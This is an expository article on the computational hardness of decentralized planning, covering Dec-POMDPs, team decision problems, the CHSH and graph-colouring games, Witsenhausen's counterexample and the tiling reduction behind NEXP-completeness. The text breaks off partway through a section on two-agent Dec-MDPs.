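# The computational hardness of decentralized planning and what it means for bounded agents

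## What is decentralized planning, and how is its difficulty measured?

Decentralized planning is the problem of working out in advance how each member of a team should act when all of them share a goal but each will see only part of the situation. The problem falls between operations research and artificial intelligence, and it arises with teams of robots, networks of sensors, and computers that share a communication channel. Planning for such a team is much harder than planning for a single agent, and computational complexity theory makes that comparison exact.

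A standard small example has two robots that must meet as soon as possible without radio contact. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) puts the robots on a grid with obstacles. At each step, each robot either stays put or tries to move north, south, east or west. Moves sometimes fail and leave the robot where it was. After each step, the robot senses something, perhaps only its own position.

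The two robots could agree on a cell beforehand and walk there if every move succeeded, but moves can fail. Robot 1 may be standing in the agreed cell while robot 2 is stuck three cells away, and robot 1 cannot tell. Whether robot 1 should wait or walk back along the route robot 2 probably took depends on what robot 2 does when it runs late, which should in turn depend on whether robot 1 waits.

One person with the map and the failure rates can do all the planning and write instructions for both robots, but the execution is decentralized. Once the robots set off, each has only its own instructions and sensor readings.

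### From one agent to a team

The simplest model in this family is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has one agent, a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a horizon T, the number of steps the agent acts for. The agent sees the state at every step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore earlier states and actions.

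A planner solves an MDP by working backwards from the last step. Write V_t(s) for the best expected total reward from step t onwards, starting in state s. Then

V_t(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s') ],

with V equal to zero once the horizon has passed. The planner can settle the best action for each state separately, which is why the calculation is cheap.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives a noisy observation of the state instead of seeing the state itself. Its policy therefore has to map the history, which is the sequence of observations received so far, to an action.

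The decentralized version, the Dec-POMDP, has several agents and one shared reward. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for two agents, and the general form is a tuple ⟨I, S, {A_i}, P, R, {O_i}, Z, T, b_0⟩. (The letters vary from author to author.)

- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states. For the two robots, a state is a pair of positions.
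- A_i is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- R gives the reward for a state and a joint action. There is one R for the whole team, so the agents never have a conflict of interest.
- O_i is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- Z gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to. Each agent sees only its own component.
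- T is the horizon.
- b_0 is the probability distribution over starting states.

A local policy maps one agent's histories to actions, and a joint policy is one local policy for each agent. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest expected total reward over the T steps.

The agents do not see the rewards as they act, because a reward could reveal information about the state. If they are meant to see the rewards, the modeller has to include them in the observations. The model also has no separate channel for messages, so agents communicate through ordinary actions and observations. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of one agent with an action "mark blackboard" and another with an observation "mark on blackboard".

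A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' observations, taken together, reveal the state. The two-robot problem is a Dec-MDP if each robot senses its own cell exactly, since the two readings together give the state. Each robot still has only a partial view, because nobody combines the readings while the robots are moving, so a Dec-MDP is less like an ordinary MDP than its name suggests.

### Why a belief about the state is no longer enough

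A single agent in a POMDP does not have to carry its whole history around. It can keep a belief, a probability for each state, and update it by Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b'(s') = Z(o | a, s') · Σ_s P(s' | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a),

where the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same behaviour from then on (given the same number of steps left), so the planner can treat them as one.

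The tiger problem, a common test case, shows how much this saves. A tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other, with even odds. An agent can open either door or listen, and when it listens it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After hearing the tiger on the left once, its belief in "left" rises to 0.85. A second "left" raises it to about 0.97, while a "right" instead returns it to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many times the agent has heard each side, so after ten rounds of listening there are 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible beliefs.

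The team version, as Oliehoek and Amato describe it, adds a second agent. The two agents hear independently, and neither learns what the other heard. The team gets 20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. If one listens while the other opens a door, the team gets 9 for the treasure and −101 for the tiger. If both listen, it gets −2.

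Suppose both agents have listened twice, one step remains, and agent 1 has heard "left" both times. Its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97, exactly as before. What should it do? The rewards above give these expected payoffs for the last step:

| What agent 2's policy prescribes | Agent 1 opens right | Agent 1 listens | Agent 1 opens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door away from the sound if both sounds agreed, otherwise listen | 11.1 | 3.7 | −95.7 |
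| Listen, whatever it heard | 5.7 | −2.0 | −97.7 |
| Open left, whatever it heard | −100.0 | −97.7 | −47.9 |

In the bottom row, agent 1's best action is to open the door that it is 97 percent sure has the tiger behind it, because the team's penalty is smaller when both agents open the tiger's door than when they open different doors. Agent 2's policy in that row is foolish, but the example still shows that agent 1's best action varies across the three rows even though its belief about the tiger stays the same. To choose well, agent 1 needs probabilities for what agent 2 has heard, and it needs to know the rule agent 2 uses to turn what it heard into an action.

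One can define a richer belief that covers both the state and what the other agents will do, but it depends on the other agents' policies, which the planner is still trying to find. Oliehoek and Amato conclude that such beliefs help with "what if" reasoning during planning but do not give an agent the ready-made summary that a POMDP agent has. They know of no statistic that compresses one team member's history in general without losing optimality. One method can safely merge some histories, but only those that meet a particular criterion. The planner therefore has to search among policies that map full histories to actions.

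### Counting the policies

How many such policies are there? It is enough to count deterministic ones, since every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that uses no randomness. An agent with |O| possible observations can have |O|^t different histories after t observations. Over T steps it acts on histories of length 0, 1, and so on up to T − 1, which makes (|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1) histories in all. The policy assigns one of |A| actions to each. One agent therefore has

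|A|^((|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1))

deterministic policies, and a team of two identical agents has the square of that number. In the tiger problem each agent has three actions and two observations.

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3^6 = 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 3^14, about 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 3^30, about 2 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 31 | 3^62, about 4 × 10^29 |
| 6 | 63 | 3^126, about 10^60 |

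A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would take two and a half days to get through horizon 4 and about twelve trillion years to get through horizon 5. The growth is doubly exponential because the number of histories is exponential in the horizon, and the number of policies is exponential in the number of histories. The number of policies also rises quickly with more observations. Oliehoek and Amato list a box-pushing problem for two robots, with four actions and five observations each, that has about 7 × 10^187 joint policies at horizon 4.

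There are too many policies to try them all, but that doesn't prove the problem is hard, because a clever method might never need to look at most of them. A central controller that heard everything both agents hear would have even more policies to choose from. In the tiger problem it would have nine joint actions and four joint observations, which at horizon 4 gives 9^85 policies, or about 10^81, compared with the team's 2 × 10^14. Yet the controller's problem is an ordinary POMDP, and it can use beliefs. Showing that the team's problem is harder requires a measure that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

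### Threshold questions and complexity classes

Complexity theory measures the difficulty of planning using yes/no questions. To turn a planning problem into such a question, researchers usually add a threshold K and ask whether any joint policy has an expected total reward of at least K. Finding the best joint policy and its value is at least as hard as answering this question, because comparing that value with K gives the answer.

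Theorists classify such questions by how the resources a computer needs to answer them grow with the input's length, n. The input here is the full description of the problem, including all its tables.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n^2 or n^3 steps. This is the usual formal stand-in for "tractable".
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in polynomial time once somebody supplies a solution. Whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is the textbook case.
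- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
- NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in exponential time once somebody guesses a solution, which may itself be exponentially long.

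Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is an efficient procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so any method for solving Y can also be used to solve X. ("Efficient" here means using polynomial time, or logarithmic memory when the class is P.) A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

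All of this concerns the worst case. A NEXP-complete problem can still have many instances that a laptop solves in a second.

Nobody knows whether P, NP and PSPACE are different classes. However, theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and since NEXP contains EXP, P also differs from NEXP. A NEXP-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

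Most theorists believe that EXP and NEXP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, NEXP-complete problems need more than exponential time in the worst case. If they are equal, some algorithm solves those problems in exponential time, which is far faster than trying a doubly exponential number of policies. A proof that EXP ≠ NEXP would also prove that P ≠ NP. To see why, suppose we pad each input of any NEXP problem with exponentially many blank symbols. The checking time is then polynomial in the length of the padded input, so the padded problem is in NP. If P equalled NP, a computer could solve the padded problem in polynomial time and hence the original in exponential time, so EXP would equal NEXP. Complexity Zoo's *NEXP* entry states more precisely that the two exponential classes differ exactly when some sparse problem in NP, one with few yes-instances of each length, lies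 outside P.

As of early December 2026 that proof does not exist. The theorist Lance Fortnow still described P versus NP as open, and far from a solution, in a 3 December blog post, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In October OpenAI had announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Among the consequences Fortnow lists in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) is that a computer can replace T steps of guess-and-check with about 2^(T (log log T)^3 / √(log T)) ordinary steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, which is slightly faster than before. For a NEXP problem T is exponential, say 2^n, so the saving divides an exponent of 2^n by roughly √n, and the running time stays doubly exponential for all practical purposes.

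In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow judged that the proof offers no technique for separating ordinary classes such as P and NP. It also doesn't affect the proof that P ≠ NEXP.

### Where planning for one agent stands

In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that the threshold question for a single agent is P-complete for finite-horizon MDPs and PSPACE-complete for finite-horizon POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues state both results under the condition that the horizon is smaller than the number of states. Without this limit, a very short input could require a very long plan, since a horizon of one million takes only twenty binary digits to write down. With the limit, the number of steps can't exceed the size of the input, whose tables have entries for every state.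 Hardness results proved under the limit also hold for the general problem, because removing a restriction can't make a problem easier, but the upper bounds depend on the limit.

The MDP result fits the backward calculation above, which visits each state once per step. For a POMDP, a computer can explore the tree of possible futures one branch at a time. At each history it tries every action, and for each action it adds up the values over every observation that might follow. This may take exponential time, but polynomial memory is enough because the computer has to store only the current branch, which is at most T steps deep. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, so the intractability of POMDPs is still a conjecture.

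The same walk through the tree does not work for a team. A POMDP planner can pick the best action for each history separately, because its choice on one branch does not restrict its choice on another. In a Dec-POMDP, a branch is a pair of histories, one for each agent, and agent 1 must take the same action on every branch where its own history is the same, whatever agent 2 has seen. An action that is ideal on one of these branches may be disastrous on another, as it was for the agent that heard "left" twice. The planner therefore has to consider these branches together, along with other branches that share agent 2's histories. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, under the same cap on the horizon, the threshold question for Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, even with two agents.

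## How hard is a single joint decision when each agent knows something different?

A team's problem can be hard even when each agent observes once and acts once. Economists studied this one-step problem decades before anyone defined the Dec-POMDP. Jacob Marschak introduced it as a simple model of an organization in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). Roy Radner and Marschak wrote a longer treatment, *Team Decision Problems* (1955), which Radner published as a journal article in 1962.

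In a team decision problem with two agents, chance draws a pair (x, y) from a known probability distribution. Agent 1 sees only x and takes the action f(x), while agent 2 sees only y and takes the action g(y). The planner looks for the decision rules f and g that maximize

E[u(x, y, f(x), g(y))],

where u is the payoff the agents share. (Control theorists usually minimize a cost instead, which amounts to reversing the sign.)

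As in a Dec-POMDP, the planner can't choose the best pair of actions for each (x, y) separately, because f(x) must be the same for every y that can occur with x.

### A game the team cannot always win

In a small example, two agents each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. The team wins if the answers differ when both inputs are 1 and match in the other three cases. Physicists call this the CHSH game.

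An informed planner, who saw both inputs and gave both answers, would always win, by answering 0 and 1 when both inputs are 1 and answering 0 and 0 otherwise. To do as well, the team would need rules with

f(0) = g(0), f(0) = g(1), f(1) = g(0), f(1) ≠ g(1).

The three equations make all four values equal, which contradicts the inequality. Every pair of rules therefore fails on at least one of the four equally likely inputs. If both agents always answer 0, they fail on exactly one, so the highest possible chance of winning is 3/4.

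The agents cannot do better by rolling a die together before the game and letting the result r select a pair of rules (f_r, g_r). For each r the team wins at most 3/4 of the time, so its average over all r is at most 3/4 too. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, prove that shared random numbers do not help one-step teams in general, provided the numbers are independent of everything else in the problem.

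### From graph colouring to NP-hardness

The bit game has only four requirements, and it is easy to see that they clash. A large problem may have thousands, and it can be very hard to tell whether any pair of rules meets them all. This can be proved using the 3-colouring problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether each vertex of a graph can be given one of three colours so that every edge joins two vertices of different colours.

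Any graph can be turned into a game for two agents. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee picks a vertex at random and shows it to both agents. On tails, the referee picks an edge at random and shows one end to each agent, choosing at random who gets which end. Each agent names one of three colours. The colours must match if the agents saw the same vertex and differ if they saw adjacent ones.

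The team can win every time exactly when the graph is 3-colourable:

- If the graph has a 3-colouring, the agents agree on one beforehand and both answer from it, so they never lose.
- If some rules f and g never lose, the heads questions force f(v) = g(v) at every vertex v. Both agents are therefore using the same colouring. The tails questions then force the two ends of every edge to have different colours, so this colouring is a valid one.

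Writing down the game's payoff table takes polynomial time, so a fast method for finding the best joint policy would give a fast method for 3-colouring, and hence for every problem in NP. A planner who saw both agents' vertices would win on any graph by answering "red, red" for a repeated vertex and "red, blue" for an edge.

On a triangle the agents give each vertex its own colour, and the value of the game is 1. The complete graph on four vertices has an edge between each of its six pairs of vertices. If the agents use the same colouring on this graph, two vertices must share a colour, so at least one of the six edges fails. The team then wins with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2 · 5/6 = 11/12, and a colouring in which only one pair of vertices shares a colour achieves this. If the agents' rules differ at even one vertex, they lose whenever the referee shows that vertex to both, which happens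 with probability 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8. That is worse than losing with probability 1/12, so the value is 11/12.

The threshold question for team decision problems also belongs to NP. A joint policy is just a list with one action for each observation, so a computer can add up its expected payoff in polynomial time. Unlike the intractability of Dec-POMDPs, the intractability of one-step team problems therefore depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. (Whether a nearly optimal joint policy is easier to find is a separate question.)

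### How many actions it takes

The colouring game gives each agent three actions. In 1982 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, worked out how few actions are enough to make the problem hard. In their version, which has no probabilities, each pair of observations has a list of acceptable action pairs, and the question is whether some rules always produce an acceptable pair. A computer can answer this in linear time if each agent has two actions, but the question is NP-complete if one agent has two actions and the other has three.

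When each agent has two actions, every requirement can be written as statements of the form "agent 1 answers 0 on x, or agent 2 answers 1 on y". If agent 1 answers 1 on x, agent 2 must answer 1 on y, which may determine another answer, and so on. This problem is known as 2-SAT, and following these chains solves it quickly. With a third action, the chain can stop, because ruling out one answer still leaves two. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis use this freedom to encode 3-SAT. In their reduction, a linked pair of three-way answers records the values of two logical variables at once, so a condition on three variables becomes a condition on one answer from each agent.

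*On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) shows that planning for a team can still be hard when each agent has only two actions. Deciding whether such a team can always succeed is easy, but if it can't, finding the rules that succeed most often is NP-hard, even when every outcome is scored either 0 or 1. Logic has the same split. 2-SAT is easy, but finding the largest number of its conditions that can hold together is NP-complete, and the paper's proof reduces this second problem to the team's. The bit game above is a tiny case in which the conflict is obvious and the planner only has to choose which requirement to give up.

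They also proved that adding a third agent makes even the always-succeed question NP-complete when each agent has two actions. The proof works much like the colouring game. Each agent receives the name of a logical variable and answers true or false. If all three receive the same variable, their answers must match. Each condition in a 3-SAT formula rules out one combination of three answers.

Some kinds of structure in the observations make the problem easier. Suppose two agents measure the same quantity on a scale from 1 to n, and their readings never differ by more than a fixed amount D. Tsitsiklis and Athans give a method for the always-succeed question that moves along the scale, keeping track only of the answers near the current position and those at the start of the scale. Its running time is polynomial in n but exponential in D.

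### Sensors that vote

Decentralized detection is a practical version of the team problem. In the form that Tsitsiklis and Athans analyse, two sensors each take a reading and send one bit to a fusion center. The center is a processor that decides between two hypotheses, H0 and H1, where H1 might be that an aircraft is present. It declares H1 only if both bits are 1. The planner wants the sensor rules that make errors least likely.

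Suppose sensor 2 has settled on a rule. Sensor 1's bit matters only when sensor 2 sends a 1, so after a reading y₁ sensor 1 should send a 1 if

P(H1) · P(y₁ | H1) · P(bit 2 is 1 | H1, y₁) > P(H0) · P(y₁ | H0) · P(bit 2 is 1 | H0, y₁).

If the two readings are independent given the hypothesis, y₁ drops out of the last factor on each side. Sensor 1 then only has to compare the likelihood ratio P(y₁ | H1) / P(y₁ | H0) with a fixed threshold. A sensor with N possible readings has only N + 1 threshold rules, so a computer can try every pair of rules for the two sensors. With 20 possible readings per sensor, there are 441 pairs, compared with 2^40 (about a trillion) pairs of unrestricted rules.

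When the readings are correlated in some other way, y₁ stays in those factors. The best choice may then be 0 even after a reading that points more strongly to H1, because of what that reading implies about sensor 2. The threshold argument therefore fails, and Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the problem becomes NP-complete, even if the two readings together would identify the hypothesis with certainty. They consider independence a reasonable assumption when the sensors must detect a known signal in independent noise, but say that it typically fails when the signal is unknown.

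*Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues, 2025) reports that forty years later the dependent case still had no general, computationally feasible solution. For sensors whose readings are independent and identically distributed given the hypothesis, the paper proves that an optimal plan exists and uses thresholds. Even with independent readings, choosing all the sensors' rules jointly is a complex optimization problem in general. Most researchers therefore assume independence and accept a weaker standard than the best joint policy.

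### Plans that no single agent can improve

That weaker standard is the agent-by-agent optimum, a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing its own policy alone. The control literature calls it "person-by-person optimal", and game theorists would recognize it as a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two robots must each choose a meeting place without any information, and the team receives these payoffs:

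| | Agent 2 goes north | Agent 2 goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes north | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 goes south | 0 | 6 |

If both robots plan to go south and one switches alone, the payoff falls from 6 to 0. "Both south" is therefore an agent-by-agent optimum, although "both north" has a higher payoff.

This matters because planning one agent at a time can miss the best joint policy. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) describes the usual procedure: fix every agent's policy except one, find that agent's best policy, move to the next agent, and stop when no agent can raise the team's payoff by changing only its own policy. The payoff never falls along the way, and the result is called an agent-by-agent optimum. The best joint policy is always such an optimum, but the procedure may stop at a different one.

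The colouring game contains the same trap. If both agents answer "red" at every vertex of the triangle, they win every heads question and lose every tails question, so they win half the time. If agent 1 switches to blue at one vertex, the team starts losing when both agents see that vertex and starts winning when agent 1 sees it and agent 2 sees a neighbour. Each case has probability 1/6, so the gain and the loss cancel. The same is true at the other two vertices, so agent 1 cannot raise the team's chances above one half alone, but the team could win every time if both agents changed their rules.

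Tsitsiklis and Athans consider an agent-by-agent optimum relatively easy to find, but they say there is no simple test for whether it is also the best joint policy. They call this "really the source of the difficulty".

### Radner's exception

In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian team, an agent-by-agent optimum is always the best joint policy. The unknown quantities in such a team follow bell curves, each agent sees a linear function of them plus bell-curve noise, actions are real numbers, and the team minimizes a quadratic loss that curves upwards in the actions. Radner proved in 1962 that the optimal rules are unique and linear, so each agent multiplies its observation by a fixed number (or a fixed matrix, if it observes several things).

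Gattami (2012), in *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization*, works through an example. An unknown x has mean 0 and variance 1, and each of two agents sees x plus its own independent noise of variance 1. The cost can be written as

(x − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂²,

so the agents want their actions to add up to x, but large actions are expensive. If both agents knew x, each would choose x/3. An agent that sees yᵢ estimates x as yᵢ/2, which suggests that it should choose yᵢ/6. The expected cost of that plan is 0.611. The optimal rule is yᵢ/5, with a cost of 0.600.

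If agent 1 puts its best estimate into the full-information plan, it wrongly assumes that its partner will also contribute y₁/6. The partner acts on its own noisy reading, so agent 1 should expect it to contribute only y₁/12. Each agent therefore has to contribute a little more.

If the agents multiply their observations by k₁ and k₂, the expected cost works out to

(1 − k₁ − k₂)² + 3k₁² + 3k₂².

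This function is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point at k₁ = k₂ = 1/5. Agent 1's best reply to k₂ is (1 − k₂)/4. If one agent starts at 0 and the two take turns replying, their multipliers go 1/4, 3/16, 13/64 and so on, converging to 1/5. The same procedure that left the robots in the south therefore finds the optimum here. Letting the robots go north with probabilities p and q would make their game smooth too, but a gradual move from south to north would first lower their expected payoff. That payoff is 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q), which is 6 when both go south and only 4 when both probabilities are one half.

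The bowl shows only that 1/5 is the best multiplier for a linear rule. Gattami's proof shows that no curved rule does better. Under the best linear rules, the remaining error that matters for agent i is uncorrelated with yᵢ, since otherwise a different multiplier would reduce it. Uncorrelated variables that jointly follow a bell curve are independent, so agent i can't predict any of this error from yᵢ by any rule, linear or not. With more agents, the planner finds the multipliers by solving a system of linear equations, which computers do quickly.

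Yüksel and Saldi present a more general version, in which the cost has to be convex and smooth but not necessarily quadratic. Without smoothness, planning one agent at a time can fail. Suppose two agents choose numbers a and b between 0 and 1 and receive a + b − 3|a − b|, which is not smooth where a = b. At (0, 0) either agent loses by moving alone, so planning one agent at a time stops there, although together they could reach (1, 1) and receive 2. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows how to find optimal rules for piecewise-linear payoffs using linear programming.

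Making the actions continuous does not by itself make the problem easy. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) considered teams whose observations and actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and whose cost changes only gradually but need not be convex. They showed that an algorithm can approximate the lowest cost to within ε in time polynomial in 1/ε, with the same polynomial for every such problem, if and only if P = NP.

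### When one agent's action changes what another sees

In all the examples so far, chance alone determines what the agents observe. Control theorists call such teams static. In a dynamic team, at least one agent's action affects what another agent sees. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that this change can make linear rules suboptimal, even if everything else stays linear, quadratic and Gaussian.

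His counterexample, as Gattami (2017), in *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive*, writes it, has two agents. Agent 1 sees a random number x exactly and shifts it by an amount a, which costs k·a². Agent 2 sees the shifted number x + a with noise added, and chooses b to match it. The total cost is

k·a² + (x + a − b)².

Suppose x has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and k = 0.04. Under linear rules, agent 1 can only shrink or stretch x. It can leave x almost unchanged, so that agent 2 makes an error about as large as the noise, or it can incur the cost of cancelling x almost completely. The best linear rules of either kind have an expected cost of about 0.96.

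Now let agent 1 move every positive x to +5 and every negative x to −5. The shifts cost about 0.40 on average. Agent 2 sees +5 or −5 plus noise and can tell which from the sign of its reading, with an error rate of about three in ten million. The matching error almost disappears, so the total cost is about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rules.

Agent 1's action both changes the number and gives agent 2 information about it. Control theorists call the second effect signalling. Gattami points out that if one removes the penalty on *a*, limits its average size instead and lets agent 2 see only *a* plus noise, recovering *x* becomes the standard engineering problem of sending a message over a noisy channel. A good code usually spaces its signals out so that noise can't make one look like another, which a straight-line rule doesn't do.

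The rule with two values is not optimal either. In 2017, Gattami reported that the optimal rules were still unknown. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis offered an explanation in 1986 by proving that a discrete version of the problem, with whole numbers and arbitrary probability tables in place of the bell curves, is NP-complete. Their result is about the family of discrete problems as a whole, so it doesn't show that Witsenhausen's original case is intractable.

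Agent 1 has no reason to signal if agent 2 already knows everything that agent 1 knew when it acted. Agent 2 can then work out agent 1's action from the agreed rule and subtract its effect. In *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, Ho and Chu (1972) studied this arrangement, called partially nested, for Gaussian teams with quadratic payoffs. The dynamic problem then reduces to a static one of Radner's kind, and linear rules are optimal again.

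A Dec-POMDP with more than one step is usually a dynamic team without this nesting, because an agent's action can change the state and the other agents then observe the result. Yüksel and Saldi describe Witsenhausen's method for turning any dynamic team with finitely many possible observations into a static one. The method treats the observations as independent of the actions and reweights the payoffs to correct for this. For a Dec-POMDP, however, the new payoff table has an entry for every combination of histories and actions, so its size grows exponentially with the horizon.

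## Why is planning over many steps NEXP-complete?

The colouring game in the one-step problem needs a payoff table with entries for every vertex, so its input is at least as large as the graph. When a team acts over many steps, each agent can receive the name of a vertex one bit at a time. After 40 steps an agent remembers one of about a trillion names, although the problem's description only has to specify a coin toss and a count to 40. A short input can therefore define a game on an enormous graph, which raises the problem's complexity from NP to NEXP.

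Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis pointed out in 1986 that planning for a team over many steps must be NP-hard, since it includes the one-step problem. In 2000 Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents, as long as the horizon is smaller than the number of states. They proved the same for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents, but left the two-agent case open. In 2002, in a longer version of the paper written with Robert Givan, they proved that Dec-MDPs with two agents are NEXP-complete too.

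### Guess a joint policy, then check it

Half of the theorem is an upper bound. The threshold question for Dec-POMDPs is in NEXP because a computer can check a guessed joint policy in exponential time.

A joint policy for two agents consists of one table per agent, listing an action for every observation history. The horizon T is smaller than the number of states |S|, so an agent with |O| ≥ 2 possible observations has fewer than |O|^|S| histories. This bound is exponential in the input size, so a computer can write down both tables in exponential time.

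It then has to work out how good the policy is. Write Pr(h₁, h₂, s) for the probability that the team reaches state s while agent 1 has history h₁ and agent 2 has history h₂. The tables determine the joint action a at that point, so the probabilities one step later are

Pr(h₁o₁, h₂o₂, s') = Σ_s Pr(h₁, h₂, s) · P(s' | s, a) · Z(o₁, o₂ | a, s').

The expected total reward is the sum of Pr(h₁, h₂, s) · R(s, a) over all states and all pairs of equally long histories. There are exponentially many pairs, so computing the sum also takes exponential time. The tiger problem at horizon 5 has only 341 pairs, so a laptop can evaluate one joint policy almost instantly, but finding a good policy is hard.

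The proof needs the cap on the horizon to limit the size of the tables. Without the cap, T could be exponential in the length of the input, and just writing down a policy would take doubly exponential time. In 2002, Bernstein and colleagues described the exact complexity for arbitrary horizons as an open problem.

### A board with exponentially many cells

The other half of the theorem is the lower bound: every problem in NEXP reduces to planning for a team. It is enough to reduce one NEXP-complete problem, and Bernstein and colleagues use the tiling problem, which asks whether square tiles can fill an n × n board. The input contains:

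- the board size n, in binary;
- a list of tile types, tile-0 to tile-k, with unlimited copies of each;
- a set H of pairs (t, t'), meaning that t' may stand immediately to the right of t;
- a similar set V for vertical neighbours.

A tiling is consistent if tile-0 occupies the corner cell (0, 0), every pair of horizontal neighbours satisfies H, and every pair of vertical neighbours satisfies V. The problem is to decide whether a consistent tiling exists.

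Some tiling problems are easy to answer. If the only pair in H is (tile-0, tile-1), then no board wider than two cells has a consistent tiling, because no tile can go to the right of tile-1. But tiles can also simulate a computer. Each row of the board represents the computer's memory at one step, with one tile per memory cell, and the next row represents the next step. H and V can enforce the machine's rules because what happens to a memory cell in one step depends only on that cell and its neighbours. Where the machine has more than one possible next step, more than one tile fits. In this encoding, a consistent tiling is a complete record of a successful run.

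The binary encoding of n makes these runs exponentially long. A board with 2^20 cells on each side has about a trillion cells, but its side length takes only 21 binary digits. If n were written as a row of n marks, a computer could guess a tiling and check it in time polynomial in the length of the input, and the problem would only be in NP.

### Asking two agents about the same board

The proof from 2000 turns any tiling instance into a game much like the colouring game. Each agent receives the address of one of two randomly chosen cells and answers with a tile. The team receives −1 if the answers break any of three rules and 0 otherwise. If the cells are the same, the tiles must match. If agent 1's cell is directly to the left of or directly above agent 2's, the tiles must obey H or V respectively. If agent 1 has the corner cell, it must answer tile-0.

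The threshold K is 0, so the question is whether the team can avoid the penalty with certainty. It can if a consistent tiling exists, because both agents can answer from it. Conversely, a team that never incurs the penalty must be using a single tiling, as in the colouring game. That tiling must be consistent, because the team's answers about neighbours and the corner never break a rule. A 4 × 4 board has 256 equally likely pairs of cells, so a team that breaks a rule on just one pair has an expected reward of −1/256, which is below the threshold.

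So far this is the one-step argument on a larger board. The difficulty is asking these questions with a small Dec-POMDP. The reduction must run in polynomial time, and it has to write out tables with entries for every state, so it can use only polynomially many states. If the state stored both addresses, it would need n^4 different values, or about 10^24 for the board with 2^20 cells on a side.

Bernstein and colleagues therefore have the environment reveal the addresses one bit at a time and discard each bit afterward. The agents can still use the complete addresses because their policies depend on their whole histories.

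The environment does have to establish by the end whether the cells are the same or adjacent. If the bits arrive in the right order, it can do this along the way with a few finite automata, which are devices with a small fixed memory. To check whether the cells are the same, an automaton only has to store whether any two corresponding bits have differed so far. Checking whether they are adjacent is slightly more complicated. Adding 1 to a binary number changes any 1s at its low end to 0s and the next 0 to a 1, and the other bits stay the same. So if agent 2's cell is immediately to the right of agent 1's, the pairs of column bits, read from the low end, are (1, 0) zero or more times, then (0, 1) once, then equal pairs only. All the row bits must also be equal.

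*Competition adds complexity*, by Goldsmith and Mundhenk, gives a later and simpler version of this check. Each question is about either one cell or two neighbouring cells. The type is fixed at the start, and the agents never learn which it is. On a 4 × 4 board there are 40 equally likely questions: 16 about a single cell, 12 about horizontal neighbours and 12 about vertical neighbours. The team's reward is 1 for acceptable answers and −64 for unacceptable ones, so a single failure outweighs success on the other 39 questions.

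### Five phases for two agents

In the game from 2000, the state records how the two cells are related, and neither agent sees this. A Dec-MDP doesn't allow this, because the agents' observations must together reveal the state. Adding a third agent solves the problem. It sees the whole state but has only one action, which affects nothing, so it can't pass on what it knows. With only two agents, at least one agent that has to choose a tile must see the relation between the cells.

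If both agents knew how their cells were related, the game would no longer test whether a consistent tiling exists. Suppose again that (tile-0, tile-1) is the only pair in H, and that V allows every pair. No consistent tiling exists, but the agents could avoid every penalty by answering tile-0 and tile-1 for horizontal neighbours and both answering tile-0 in every other case.

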